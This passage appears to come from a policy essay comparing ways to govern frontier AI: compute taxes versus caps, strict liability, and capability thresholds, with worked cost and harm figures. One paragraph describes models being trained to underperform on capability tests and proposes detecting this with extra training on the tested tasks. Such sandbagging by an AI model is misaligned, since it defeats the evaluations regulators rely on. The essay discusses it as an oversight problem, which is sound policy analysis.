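A government could also tax large training runs instead of forbidding them. The main argument for a tax is that officials do not have to know which runs are valuable. At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million. Suppose one company expects to earn $500 million from such a run and another expects $100 million. A tax of $70 million per run would raise the total cost to about $140 million, so the first company would go ahead and the second would not. The illustrative cap would forbid both runs. A tax would also raise money that the government could spend on safety research.

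The economist Martin Weitzman, whose work on catastrophic climate change came up earlier, showed in 1974 when a tax is better than a fixed limit. If the regulator is unsure what restraint will cost companies, the advantage of a tax is approximately

V × (c − b) ÷ (2 × c²)

Here V is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, c is how steeply the marginal cost rises as the limit gets stricter, and b is how steeply marginal harm rises with compute. The tax is better if c is larger than b. A fixed limit is better if harm rises steeply, because a tax that is slightly too low could let companies use amounts of compute far into the dangerous range.

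This reasoning favours a tax for AI harms that increase steadily with capability, as those from common cybercrime may. It favours a cap if a loss of control suddenly becomes likely above some level of compute. The case for a cap is weaker if nobody knows that level. If it is equally likely to be in any of the three tenfold steps between 10²⁵ and 10²⁸ FLOP, each step adds a third of the expected harm, and there is no obvious place to set a cap.

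A tax would have to be enormous to have the same effect as the illustrative cap. The largest run today, assumed to use 10²⁷ FLOP, costs about $700 million at 2024 prices. If the developer keeps to that budget, the tax must make compute a hundred times as expensive to shrink the run to 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer would then pay $7 million for compute and $693 million in tax. A company that hoped to dominate the industry might increase its budget instead. The AI Futures Project lists taxes among possible ways to slow development but does not work out a proposal.

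Legal liability also puts a price on risk. *Keep the Future Human* combines its cap with strict liability for the most capable and autonomous systems, so developers would pay for damage even if they were not at fault. Models trained with less than a tenth of the capped compute, or below an even lower threshold, could qualify for ordinary liability rules. Liability gives companies a reason to avoid harms they could pay for, but no company could compensate for human extinction.

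### Capability thresholds instead of compute caps

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute, and would have a qualified agency set them. Diario TI reports that the agency could block the training or use of a model that passed a threshold without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei has not proposed any values for the thresholds.

Under a capability threshold, a company could earn permission to continue by making its model safer, which fits Amodei's view that careful development can keep the risk small. A compute cap forbids a large training run however safe it is. Capability thresholds also work better when new methods appear. A compute cap has to be lowered as algorithms become more efficient, but the ability to break into a corporate network is equally dangerous whether a model took 10²⁷ or 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

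Scher and colleagues would also rather limit capabilities, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. By the time a test shows that a model has passed a capability threshold, someone could already steal it or the company could use it internally. Amodei's proposal partly addresses this problem by requiring risk assessments when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release. Regulators could then stop a training run, but they would have to rely on forecasts and tests of unfinished models.

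Companies might also train their models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and checking whether its score jumps. A common measure would make the thresholds harder to dispute. According to Diario TI, Amodei welcomed OpenAI's suggestion of perplexity as a step towards one.

Koessler and colleagues recommend setting such thresholds by choosing a maximum acceptable risk, modelling how AI could lead to harm, and finding the capabilities at which the risk would exceed that maximum. In the earlier cybercrime estimates, a publicly available model that completed the network test in 2 of 10 attempts added $55.9 billion of harm a year, and one that completed it in 6 of 10 added $67.9 billion. If a government accepted at most $60 billion of added harm a year, and harm rose in a straight line between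 those points, the threshold would be about 3.4 successes in 10.

That threshold is only as reliable as the harm model behind it. If cybercrime without AI costs $250 billion a year instead of the assumed $500 billion, both estimates halve, and even the stronger model stays well below the government's maximum. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a rule based only on risk estimates would give companies a reason to understate them.
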